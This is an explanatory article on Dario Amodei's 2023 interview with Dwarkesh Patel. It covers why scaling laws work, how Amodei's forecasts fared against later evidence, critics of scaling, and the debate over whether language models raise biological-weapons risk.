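# Dario Amodei's 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel on scaling, misuse and alignment

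## The interview and its explanation of why scaling works

On 8 August 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a two-hour interview with Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, under the title *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*. Amodei, a physicist by training, had been vice president of research at OpenAI, where he helped develop the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to Singju Post's *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), the transcript of a public event. Anthropic then had about 150 staff and had just released Claude 2, the second version of its chatbot. Two weeks before the interview came out, Amodei had warned a US Senate subcommittee that AI might soon help people carry out biological attacks.

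Amodei gave few interviews at the time. He told Patel that he kept a low profile on purpose because he had seen people come to depend on a crowd's approval and then struggle to change their minds in public. The conversation covers misuse (people deliberately using AI systems to cause harm), alignment (making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend), the security of Anthropic's models, competition with China and whether Claude might be conscious. Much of it assumes that AI systems keep improving as developers make them larger and train them on more data, a premise Patel raised in his first question.

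### What scaling means

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). In pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, the model predicts the next token across large amounts of existing text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions.

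This process lowers a number called the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the fourth. The loss on that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, 0.01 gives 4.6, and 1 gives zero. The average loss over a large body of text measures how badly the model predicts.

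A scaling law is a measured pattern in which the loss falls smoothly as model size, data and computing power grow. It is usually a power law, with the loss proportional to N^−α, where N is, for example, the number of parameters and α is a measured constant. Every tenfold increase in N then multiplies the loss by the same factor. Amodei, Jared Kaplan and other researchers published such laws for language models in 2020, and Kaplan later co-founded Anthropic with Amodei.

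Reinforcement learning (RL) comes after pre-training. In RL, the model acts, receives a score, and is adjusted towards whatever scored well. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes it as the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. The pre-training loss does not depend on RL, so Amodei's 2023 explanation of scaling is about pre-training, although he expected RL to matter more once models began to take actions over long periods.

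Amodei thought a better predictor of text would also be more intelligent because text is full of places where only understanding gives the right continuation. To finish "two plus two equals", a model has to add. He also gave the example of a story in which Mary puts an item in a room and Chuck removes it while she is not looking. To continue the story correctly, a model has to keep track of what Mary wrongly believes. GPT-1, which Alec Radford built at OpenAI, convinced him. It was built to predict text, but with a little further training it could also translate or solve logic puzzles, and Amodei described it to Patel as "halfway to everywhere".

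### The long-tail explanation

Amodei said that nobody knows why scaling works. He called it almost entirely an empirical fact and described his own explanation as hand-waving. He borrowed from the physics of long-tailed distributions, in which a few things are very common and a great many are rare. In his account, language has some patterns that appear everywhere, such as the order of nouns and verbs, and many others that are increasingly subtle and rare. A small model learns the common patterns, and each tenfold increase in scale lets it learn more of the rare ones.

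The idea becomes exact if we assume that the k-th most common pattern is needed in a share of cases proportional to k^−(1+a), where a is some positive number. A model that has learned the n most common patterns still fails wherever it needs a rarer one, so its error is proportional to the sum of k^−(1+a) over every k greater than n. For large n, that sum is close to n^−a divided by a, so the error falls as a power law in n.

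If a = 0.3, the most common pattern accounts for about a quarter of all cases and the ten most common for 58%, which leaves 42% uncovered. The top hundred leave 21%, the top thousand 11% and the top ten thousand 5%. Each tenfold increase in the number of patterns halves the uncovered share, because 10^−0.3 is almost exactly one half. The gains never stop, but each halving takes ten times as many additional patterns as the one before.

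Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) had worked out this argument formally in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* a few months before the interview. They call the patterns "quanta", indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill that a network either has or lacks, and derive how loss depends on parameters and data. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, a network with ten times the parameters holds ten times the quanta, and the loss above its floor falls as N^−a, where N is the number of parameters. (Amodei pictured a bucket whose size has to match the volume of water, with the water representing data.) If a network also needs some minimum number of examples to learn a quantum, learning the rarer quanta takes disproportionately larger datasets, and the exponent for data is only a/(1+a). When a = 0.3, the data exponent is 0.23, so ten times the data removes about 41% of the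 loss above the floor, while ten times the parameters removes half.

Michaud and colleagues tested the mechanism on an artificial problem that they built to fit it. The problem had 500 subtasks, each of which asked whether the sum of three particular bits in a string was odd or even, and the frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law. Small networks trained on the mixture learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. They learned each one fairly suddenly, but the average loss fell smoothly. This establishes that the mechanism can produce scaling laws when the data have the right structure. It is harder to establish whether language has that structure, and there is little evidence that it does. For the Pythia models, a family of openly available language models, the researchers measured an exponent of about 0.083, far below the 0.3 in the example above. At that rate, a model with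 ten times the parameters has a loss only 17% lower, and halving the loss takes a model some 4,000 times larger.

They then tried to find the quanta directly. Using the smallest Pythia model, they grouped 10,000 tokens by which parameters the model relied on to predict each one, and checked whether the group sizes fell off at the predicted rate. The theory implied a slope of −1.08, and they measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The result agrees with the prediction, but the margin of error is more than twice the exponent being tested (about 0.08), so a wide range of other values would have agreed too.

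Amodei also mentioned a rival explanation by Kaplan that does not rely on discrete skills. In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) suppose that the data, however complicated they look, lie on a surface (a manifold) with a limited number of independent directions, d, and that a network approximates a smooth function over this surface. More parameters let the network divide the surface into smaller regions and fit each more closely. In d dimensions, N regions have a width proportional to N^−1/d. A straight-line fit inside each region leaves an error proportional to the width squared, and the loss is proportional to the square of that error, which gives an exponent of about 4/d. Larger networks therefore improve more slowly when the data vary in more directions. Sharma and Kaplan confirmed the relation with artificial data whose dimension they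 could set, and also tested it on image classifiers and GPT-type language models. The formula gives a dimension of about 48 for the Pythia exponent.

Both theories predict a power law, so a smooth loss curve cannot show which is right. In the quanta model, a growing network adds separate skills, while in the other theory it becomes more accurate everywhere at once. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quanta model predicts the exponent for parameters well but usually underestimates the one for training steps, so real networks gain more from longer training than it predicts. The quanta model treats skills as learned in parallel, each at a speed set by its frequency. The 2025 paper proposes a "Domino" model in which skills are learned one after another. Under the kind of optimiser that developers commonly use, this makes the two exponents equal, which seems closer to published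 measurements. But if frequencies fall off exactly as 1/k (so that a = 0), both the quanta and Domino models predict no improvement with size, which is plainly wrong, and the paper uses a third, geometric model for that case.

In 2023, Amodei thought it made sense that more scale would capture more of the distribution, but he was puzzled that improvement was so smooth in both parameters and data. The theories don't overturn this view, because they derive the smoothness from an assumed regularity in the data, either a power law of frequencies or a fixed dimension, and nobody has firmly shown that language has either.

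### Why loss is predictable and single skills are not

Patel then asked whether Anthropic could at least predict the loss at which a given ability would appear. Amodei said this was much less predictable than the loss itself. Researchers can sometimes forecast the loss to several significant figures, a precision he had not seen outside physics. But when he worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3, he could not tell in advance when arithmetic or programming would arrive, and sometimes they arrived very abruptly. He compared the loss to a climate average and a single skill to the weather on a particular day.

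Part of the reason is averaging. The loss sums over an enormous number of small predictions, and sudden gains on some of them happen at many different scales, so together they add up to a smooth curve. This happened in the experiment with 500 subtasks.

His addition example points to a second reason. Researchers who check only whether a model answers a sum correctly see no progress for a long time and then a sudden jump. If they look instead at the probability the model assigns to the right answer, they may see it climb from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand to one in a thousand, well before the model gives that answer. A model usually outputs the answer it rates most likely, so the right answer can become a thousand times more probable without appearing in the output. Over that rise, the loss on the right answer halves from 13.8 to 6.9, while the test score stays at zero.

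Longer answers exaggerate the effect. If a sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets each digit right independently with probability 0.5, the whole answer is right 0.5^5 of the time, or about 3%. At 0.9 per digit, the whole answer is right 59% of the time, and at 0.99, 95%. Steady progress on the digits therefore looks like a sudden jump to anyone who marks only complete answers. Schaeffer and colleagues, whose work Michaud and colleagues discuss, suggest that the metric, rather than a change in the model, produces the best-known examples of abilities that appear abruptly.

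In the artificial problem, the jumps were real under any metric, because the loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped. In the Pythia models, predictions of most tokens improved gradually over several model sizes, and only some tokens showed a single sharp drop in loss. Michaud and colleagues caution that even these drops may be noise, since they had only one training run per size. They concede that their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. Amodei did not choose between the two views. He spoke both of circuits "snapping into place" and of a continuous process behind the scenes, and he did not know whether the circuit for addition starts out weak and grows or exists early and works badly.

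Changing the metric also doesn't solve the forecasting problem. Even if accuracy per digit rises smoothly, a forecaster still has to know at what scale it will pass 0.9, and for most abilities that matter, nobody has a comparable unit to measure. Michaud and colleagues suggest that one could forecast a skill from how often it helps to predict the training text, but for a skill such as planning an experiment, that frequency is unknown. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) published the pre-training losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed loss as a shared measure for developers. Eliezer Yudkowsky responded, as quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on that scale. Kaplan does say that loss can forecast how strong a model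 will be after pre-training. But overall strength is again an average, so Amodei's distinction still holds. He used the same reasoning about hidden progress to explain his worry about biological weapons, where the risk depends on when models acquire one particular skill.

Amodei did not expect scale to determine what a model should value or do. Predicting text teaches a model facts about the world, but in his view it leaves that question open, however accurate the predictions become.

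### The big blob of compute hypothesis

Amodei came to his view of scaling through experiments, years before any of these theories. His first job in AI was at a US laboratory of the Chinese company Baidu, under Andrew Ng, where his task was to build the best speech recognition system he could. He added layers to the network, trained it for longer, gave it more data, and saw the same improvement each time. He supposed that this pattern was specific to speech. He credited the discovery partly to luck, because he had plenty of data and processors and was told to make the system work, while an academic researcher would have been under pressure to invent something clever.

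Shortly before OpenAI began, Amodei met Ilya Sutskever, one of its future founders, who told him that the models "just want to learn". Amodei compared the remark to a Zen koan. He took it to mean that networks learn by default when they have good data, enough capacity and a numerically sound set-up, so when a network fails to learn, the engineer should look for the obstacle. He also concluded from it that the pattern he had seen in speech was general. Between 2014 and 2017 he found the same pattern in the video game Dota and in robotics. Many colleagues regarded robotics as a counterexample, but he thought that it only lacked data, and that the usual curves appeared within the data available.

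In an internal memo, Amodei argued that a few basic inputs matter far more than clever methods, a view he called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He told Patel that the memo listed seven factors, though the number could as well have been five or nine. He also said the hypothesis resembles what the computer scientist Rich Sutton later called "The Bitter Lesson".

As Amodei recalled them in 2023, the core factors were the number of parameters, the amount of computing power, the quantity of data, the quality of data, and the loss function, meaning the goal that training rewards. If that goal is too poor or rewards the wrong thing, training produces nothing useful, however large the model. He counted these as four factors, which works only if two of them are merged. The remaining factors concern obstacles, and he had forgotten the last of them. One is symmetry, which means that an architecture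 should have the regularities of its data built in, as an image network does when it recognises a shape anywhere in a picture. He also included here a defect of older recurrent networks such as LSTMs, which process text in sequence and cannot look back freely over all of it. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, can. Another factor is conditioning, meaning how well the training process behaves numerically. He used it to explain why the optimiser Adam, which adapts its step size separately for each parameter, works better than plain SGD, which does not.

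Patel interviewed Amodei again in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, and Amodei said he still held the same hypothesis. He listed raw computing power, the quantity of data, the quality and breadth of data, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two factors to do with normalisation and conditioning. Compared with the 2023 list, length of training is new, and parameters and symmetries are gone. The omission of parameters matters less than it seems to, because the computing power used in a training run is roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens processed, so computing power and training length together imply model size. The omission of symmetries is more noticeable, because it was the only item in the 2023 list that concerned the design of the network.

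Amodei also changed his emphasis when discussing training objectives. In 2023 he treated next-word prediction as the easy case, because the text supplies the answers, and expected RL to slow developers down, because someone has to design the reward. In 2026 he listed both as objectives that scale, and said that Anthropic was seeing the same kind of gains from RL as from pre-training. Pre-training was also still improving. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's pre-training loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025.

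Both lists come from memory, so the differences between them may not mean much. In 2023 Amodei said that he had not made the memo public but probably should, for historical reasons, and no public copy has appeared as of December 2026. The memo's date is also slightly uncertain. Amodei places the hypothesis in 2017, but he told Patel in 2026 that GPT-1 "had just come out" when he wrote the memo, and OpenAI published GPT-1 in June 2018.

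Patel objected that training the LSTMs of 2017 with a large amount of compute would not have produced Claude 2, so the word "scaling" might hide how much of the progress came from better algorithms. Amodei replied that the transformer fitted the scaling hypothesis because it removed a blockage that older designs had imposed. He thought another invention of that size was possible but would only speed up progress that was already very fast.

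The reply is coherent, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute. If every successful new method is counted afterwards as the removal of an obstacle, no new method can be evidence against the view that methods matter little. Amodei also said in the interview that Anthropic had architectural improvements it called "compute multipliers", because each has the same effect as owning more computing power, and that only the staff who needed a given multiplier were told about it. This secrecy suggests that the company considers its methods valuable. It fits a narrower version of the hypothesis, in which good methods make each unit of computing power achieve more but a great deal of computing power is still needed.

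## Whether scaling continued, and what its critics said

The big blob of compute hypothesis may be hard to refute, but Amodei also made forecasts in 2023 that could be proved wrong within three years. He told Patel that within two or three years a model might pass for a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation. He expected spending on the largest models to rise by "a factor of 100 or something", and thought this money was driving most of the acceleration. He guessed that data would not run out, and doubted that RL for longer tasks would need much extra computing power. All these forecasts assumed that companies and governments would not slow development for safety reasons.

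### An hour's conversation

In the February 2026 interview, two and a half years later, Patel judged the conversation forecast basically accurate. But he was dissatisfied, because he had expected such a system to automate much white-collar work, and it had not.

How accurate the forecast was depends on how strictly one reads it. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found in 2025 that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when the researchers told it to adopt a persona, but those conversations lasted five minutes. A suspicious judge with an hour would have many more chances to notice a chatbot's habits. Amodei had described a model that "kind of sounds like" an educated person across the board, and by that looser standard he was right.

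Amodei had also expected the gap that bothered Patel. In 2023 he gave two reasons why a model could pass such a test without replacing workers. First, an AI laboratory needs a system that speeds up its best thousand experts, so it gains little from one that beats the average person at everything. Second, companies take time to work out how to fit a chatbot into their work.

In 2026 Patel called the second reason "cope". He argued that AI should be easier to bring in than a new employee, because it can read a company's entire message history in minutes and an employer can copy a model it has already vetted. Amodei replied that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is easy to install, yet large firms adopt it months later than start-ups do because they have to deal with lawyers, security permissions and old software. That explains a delay of months, but it does less to explain Patel's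 other observation, that programmers with these tools start many projects but he could see no renaissance of new software.

### The ways scaling could have failed

Amodei said in 2023 that if progress stopped, developers might have run out of data or computing power, though he did not expect either. The architecture might also be wrong, as it would be if developers were still using LSTMs. If a much larger model in 2024 turned out no better and no other architecture helped, he would blame next-word prediction itself.

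The loss would be a problem because it counts every token equally, while a good program may depend on a few rare ones. Suppose one token in 10,000 decides whether a program works, and a model raises the probability it gives to the right choice from 0.1 to 0.9. Its loss on those tokens falls from 2.30 to 0.11, but its average loss falls by only 0.0002, so training would put little weight on the improvement that mattered most. Amodei's remedy was some form of RL, where developers score what they care about.

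Something close to this happened at OpenAI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that the company's published losses for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and from reasoning models, which learn through RL to work through a problem before answering. The measurements are imperfect because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during this period and used a small test sample. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible.

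Kaplan's December 2026 article supports the same conclusion with Anthropic's own data. Its charts show each model's pre-training loss alongside its score on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports the charts' figures in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

| Model | Pre-training loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
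| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss on different text, so only losses from the same company can be compared. Among OpenAI's models, o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Pachocki maintains that methods such as RL mostly harness intelligence that pre-training has already produced. That may be true, but the table shows that scores depend heavily on those methods.

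Pre-training then started to improve again. Cotra and Denain put the turning point at February 2026, when the yearly fall in OpenAI's loss rose from about 0.022 to 0.156. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.279 in early 2025 to 0.250 in April 2026 and 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2. An unreleased model from November has reached 0.225. Raschka takes OpenAI's curve as evidence that pre-training has not plateaued.

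A shortage of data did not stop progress, though the worry had been reasonable. Under the scaling rules that DeepMind published in 2022, a hundredfold increase in computing power calls for about ten times as much text. Amodei told Patel only that there were many sources of data and many ways to generate more, and declined to go into detail. Kaplan lists synthetic (model-generated) data among the things Anthropic uses computing power for. Neither company has published how much of its training text is synthetic, so although outsiders can confirm Amodei's forecast, they can't confirm his reason for it.

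### Money, computing power and algorithms

Anthropic's company-wide spending rose about as much as Amodei expected. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Josh You puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about a ninetyfold rise on an annual basis.

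But Amodei's forecast was about the largest models, and for those the evidence suggests the opposite. Kaplan reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations each. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% of its peak would take about 69 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. At $2 an hour, that would cost roughly $140 million, about what people in the industry said the largest models cost in 2023.

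Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that Anthropic's word "most" allows for its largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. He guessed that the first version of Fable 5 used 3 × 10^26 operations. Even that would be far less than a hundredfold rise in cost.

Kaplan attributes most of the growth in capability to better algorithms. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in one training run, even with no limit on its internal research. California's and New York's laws on frontier models use that number as their threshold, so his account suggests that they may not cover some of the models they were written for.

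This seems to count against Amodei's claim that money was driving most of the acceleration, but it doesn't settle the matter, because developing better algorithms also takes computing power, which costs money. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since researchers need it to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labour and C is the computing power available for research. In this model, ten times the computing power makes progress 2.8 times faster with the same labour.

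Tadepalli applied the model to an estimate by METR, an independent evaluation group, that AI accounted for 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research. AI's share fell below half when he assumed that the company would have bought extra computing power to keep its more productive researchers supplied.

Another difficulty is that some algorithms help mainly at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A design that activates only part of the network for each token might make training 1.1 times more efficient at 10^20 operations and four times more efficient at 10^25. If a developer adopts that design while moving to the larger scale, there is no unique way to divide the gain between the algorithm and the computing power.

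Money therefore mattered, but mostly by funding research rather than ever more expensive final training runs. In 2023 Amodei listed better algorithms among the things that would multiply the effect of spending, but he gave them too little weight.

### Reinforcement learning since 2023

The forecast about RL was the least accurate. Amodei said in 2023 that around 2020 he had considered giving a model as much RL as pre-training. He had since decided this was a mistake because he had underestimated how much a model learns from text alone.

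The first published figures supported the newer view. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about 147,000 chip-hours for its reasoning model R1, or 5% to 6% of the 2.7 million used to pre-train the underlying model. But OpenAI said in April 2025 that it had used ten times as much computing power for RL on o3 as on o1. Three months later, xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 showed RL using about as much computing power as pre-training, the ratio Amodei had abandoned.

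What Amodei told Patel in February 2026 explains why the cost rose. He said Anthropic saw log-linear gains from reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks, meaning that a model's score rises by a constant amount each time the computing power is multiplied by a constant factor. If each tenfold increase adds ten points, going from 40 to 50 takes ten times the original computing power, and reaching 70 takes a thousand times.

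The total of under 10^26 operations for most 2026 Claude models includes RL, according to a clarification from Anthropic that backslashN cites. This softens the verdict, because RL became a large share of training without making total compute enormous.

Progress also sped up during the RL years. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. AP (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

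Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that the technology had progressed about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two", except for models' particular lead in programming. That is a wide margin for a forecast of two or three years. He may well have expected the general course of events, but his reasoning in 2023 relied on spending and scale, while much of the later speed came from reinforcement learning and algorithms.

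### The critics and the adopters

The psychologist Gary Marcus had argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that scaling laws are only observed regularities, like Moore's law for computer chips, and could stop holding at any time. He also argued that better prediction is not the same as comprehension, and proposed combining neural networks with systems that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Amodei accepted in 2023 that progress could hit a wall "tomorrow". He thought this unlikely because people had already said that models would not be able to reason or program, and models had since done both. The tasks that models still failed at no longer seemed to him different in kind from those they could do.

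In *AI scaling myths* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that scaling laws predict loss, while no law predicts the abilities users care about. They also argued that developers were near the limit of good training data and that commercial pressure favoured smaller models. They saw "virtually no chance" that scaling alone would lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work.

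Amodei had made the critics' point about abilities himself. The argument about data looks wrong after the losses of 2026, but the modest training runs that Kaplan describes fit the critics' expectation that developers would economise. Their conclusion about scaling alone remains untested because no leading developer relied on scaling alone.

Rich Sutton, the author of "The Bitter Lesson", has become a critic of language models. As Patel paraphrased the objection in 2026, a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars of data and a purpose-built RL exercise to learn to use a spreadsheet. People do learn from far less data. Someone who takes in 30,000 words a day has taken in about 220 million by the age of 20, while a model trained on ten trillion tokens has seen about 45,000 times as many.

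Amodei called this a genuine puzzle that probably does not matter. He places pre-training somewhere between evolution and individual learning, because a language model starts from random values while evolution has already shaped a newborn's brain. He added that a trained model adapts quickly to the text in its context. Patel asked why, in that case, companies build so many RL exercises for particular programs. Amodei compared the exercises to the text used to train GPT-2. GPT-1, trained on a narrow range of fiction, generalised poorly, and GPT-2 did better because it learned from a broad sample of the internet. He said Anthropic wants variety in RL for the same reason and does not aim to teach every skill separately.

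The comparison gives a reason to expect broad RL to generalise. But it does not explain the inefficiency, which could still matter where examples are scarce, as in a new science.

Ilya Sutskever, who had told Amodei that the models "just want to learn", also changed his emphasis. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said an age of research was following it, this time with very large computers. He argued that models generalise much worse than people and that another hundredfold increase in scale would not transform them. Kaplan's account supports him on the importance of new methods. The renewed fall in pre-training loss is evidence against the idea that the existing recipe was exhausted, though better methods probably caused much of that fall too.

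Others built forecasts on Amodei's view. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, opened a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024) with Sutskever's remark, as relayed by Amodei. He estimated that computing power and algorithmic efficiency were each growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, which together increase "effective compute" tenfold a year. He argued that extending this trend made human-level AI by 2027 plausible. His method gives algorithms as much weight as hardware, so Kaplan's disclosure weakens it less than it weakens a forecast based on spending alone.

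Patel was more cautious. His December 2023 essay *Will scaling work?* is written as a debate between a believer and a sceptic. In it, he gave a 70% probability that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would produce artificial general intelligence by 2040, and a 30% probability that the sceptic was right.

### Mathematics as a test case

Models were weak at mathematics when Amodei first spoke to Patel. He said they were only beginning to prove relatively simple theorems, made "really dumb mistakes" and could not correct themselves over a long task. Patel asked why systems that had memorised so much human knowledge had not made a single discovery. Amodei answered that their skill was not yet high enough and that scaling would change this.

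On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The conjecture, from 1859, concerns how regularly prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians have known since 1896 that a simple integral approximates the number of primes below x. The hypothesis implies that, for all but small x, the error is less than √x · ln x / (8π). There are about 38 billion primes below a trillion, and the error there is less than 1.1 million.

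Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reported the proof. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day. Alpöge guided the approach but told Zvi Mowshowitz that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

The proof answers Patel's question about discovery. It also refutes any claim that networks trained to predict text, with RL on top, cannot produce deep and original mathematics. It is weaker evidence about scale alone, because RL and better algorithms separate the Claude of 2026 from the Claude 2 of the interview. The proof supports Marcus's proposed remedy more than his prediction of a wall, because Lean is the kind of rule-following symbolic system he wanted to combine with neural networks.

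Lean also makes mathematics unusually well suited to AI, because a model can attempt a proof any number of times and learn each time whether it succeeded, without anyone having to judge whether the result is good. Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), accept that capabilities will keep improving quickly, but describe a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. They expect human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI has its effects.

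Amodei's own remaining doubt in February 2026 was nearly the same. He was very confident about tasks that can be verified, and expected AI to handle programming end to end within one or two years. He was slightly less sure about tasks that are harder to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, writing a novel or making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR. He still put the chance of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%, because he already saw skills carrying over from verifiable tasks to others.

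Rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason Patel changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), published a week before the Riemann proof, he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI research falls between mathematics and novel-writing in how easily work can be checked. An experiment returns a number, such as a lower loss, but each one uses computing power, and no program can verify in advance that it is the right one to run.

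## The warning about biological weapons

When Patel asked about discoveries, Amodei said he thought biology suited language models because biologists need to know a great many facts, and that models were "on the cusp" of being able to put those facts together. Patel then asked him to make his Senate warning about biological attacks more concrete.

### The argument from missing steps

Amodei began by saying he was not worried that people could easily get a chatbot to tell them frightening things about smallpox. They could have found most of those things with Google, and he thought such examples made the real danger harder to see. An attack requires a long series of steps, and the web covers only some of them. The knowledge needed for the steps that Amodei called "missing" is scattered across many textbooks or is not in any textbook. Much of it is tacit, like an experienced scientist's ability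 to see why a laboratory procedure has failed and what to change.

His evidence came from a project described in Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). Over six months, the company spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts, who questioned its model through a private interface without the public version's monitoring. In most areas the model rarely gave detailed, expert-level answers, but in some it often did, and larger models were more capable. Amodei told Patel that models usually could not supply the missing pieces. When they could, they still sometimes made things up, which he called "the thing that's keeping us safe".

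A model's unreliability gives some protection because an attacker needs every step to work. If a model gets each of ten independent steps right 70% of the time, it completes all ten about 3% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes all ten about 60% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, since a real attacker could repeat a failed step, but they show how a moderate gain in reliability could remove most of the protection.

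Amodei extrapolated to reach his time frame. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he estimated that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, that chip speed doubled every one to two years, and that algorithms became twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these rates imply growth of about 6 to 20 times a year, or 32 to 8,000 times over two to three years. That range is too wide to predict when models will gain a particular skill, and Amodei had told Patel earlier that single skills are hard to predict. He relied more on the trend from older models to newer ones, and on having seen other skills appear abruptly.

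In his testimony, Amodei described a "substantial risk" that, without suitable safeguards, models would supply every missing step, which could give many more people the technical ability to carry out a large-scale attack. He told Patel that this was not certain and "could be 50-50." Two to three years from the interview is August 2025 to August 2026. Under the Brier score, a common measure that squares the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens, so the outcome can't show whether Amodei was a good forecaster, although it can show whether the danger was real.

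In his testimony, Amodei placed misuse of this kind ahead of the dangers from highly autonomous systems and asked Congress to act before such misuse occurred. He recommended tighter security for chips and trained models, mandatory safety tests before release, and public funding for research on testing. He accepted that strict standards might slow AI development substantially.

### GPT-2 and the missing comparison

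Amodei had helped to raise a similar alarm in 2019, when he co-wrote the post in which OpenAI declined to release the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Patel said that in hindsight it was laughable to think GPT-2 could have done anything bad, and asked whether the new worry was better founded. Amodei replied that the post had called the decision an experiment, and that the aim was to establish a norm of caution while nobody knew what was dangerous. He compared it to the 1970s Asilomar conference, where biologists discussed the risks of recombinant DNA when these were only starting to become clear. He conceded that people also judge whether an organisation produces a lot of hype.

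This is a reasonable defence of the GPT-2 decision, but a norm of caution would justify a warning about almost any new model. Amodei's better answer was that he had "enormously more evidence" in 2023, but outsiders couldn't see that evidence.

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn made that complaint at length in *Propaganda or Science* (2023). The essay checks the biology sources cited in a policy paper about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. 1a3orn argued that a model adds to the danger only if it supplies information that people can't easily get elsewhere and a lack of information is what stops them. If other obstacles, such as growing the material in quantity, make up 99.9% of the difficulty, even a perfect tutor removes only 0.1%.

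1a3orn considered Anthropic's statements the best evidence the policy paper cited, but still found them inadequate. The company had not published its data, explained how large a "small" effect was, or said whether the experts had also spent 150 hours looking for the same information on the web. Anthropic itself had listed a comparison with a search engine as a very important experiment to run.

In the comments on *Propaganda or Science*, several readers agreed that nobody had shown the models of 2023 to be more useful than the internet for developing biological weapons. But they objected that the policy paper was about future models, and quoted its footnote disclaiming the view that existing ones were already too risky. An employee of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, added that experts may hold evidence that is too dangerous to publish. Another commenter answered that an organisation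 that wants laws based on secret information must be "absolutely above reproach" in its reasoning and should invite critics to work with it. That seems right, because secrecy, even if it is justified here, leaves the public with only Anthropic's word, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in how governments treated its competitors' open models.

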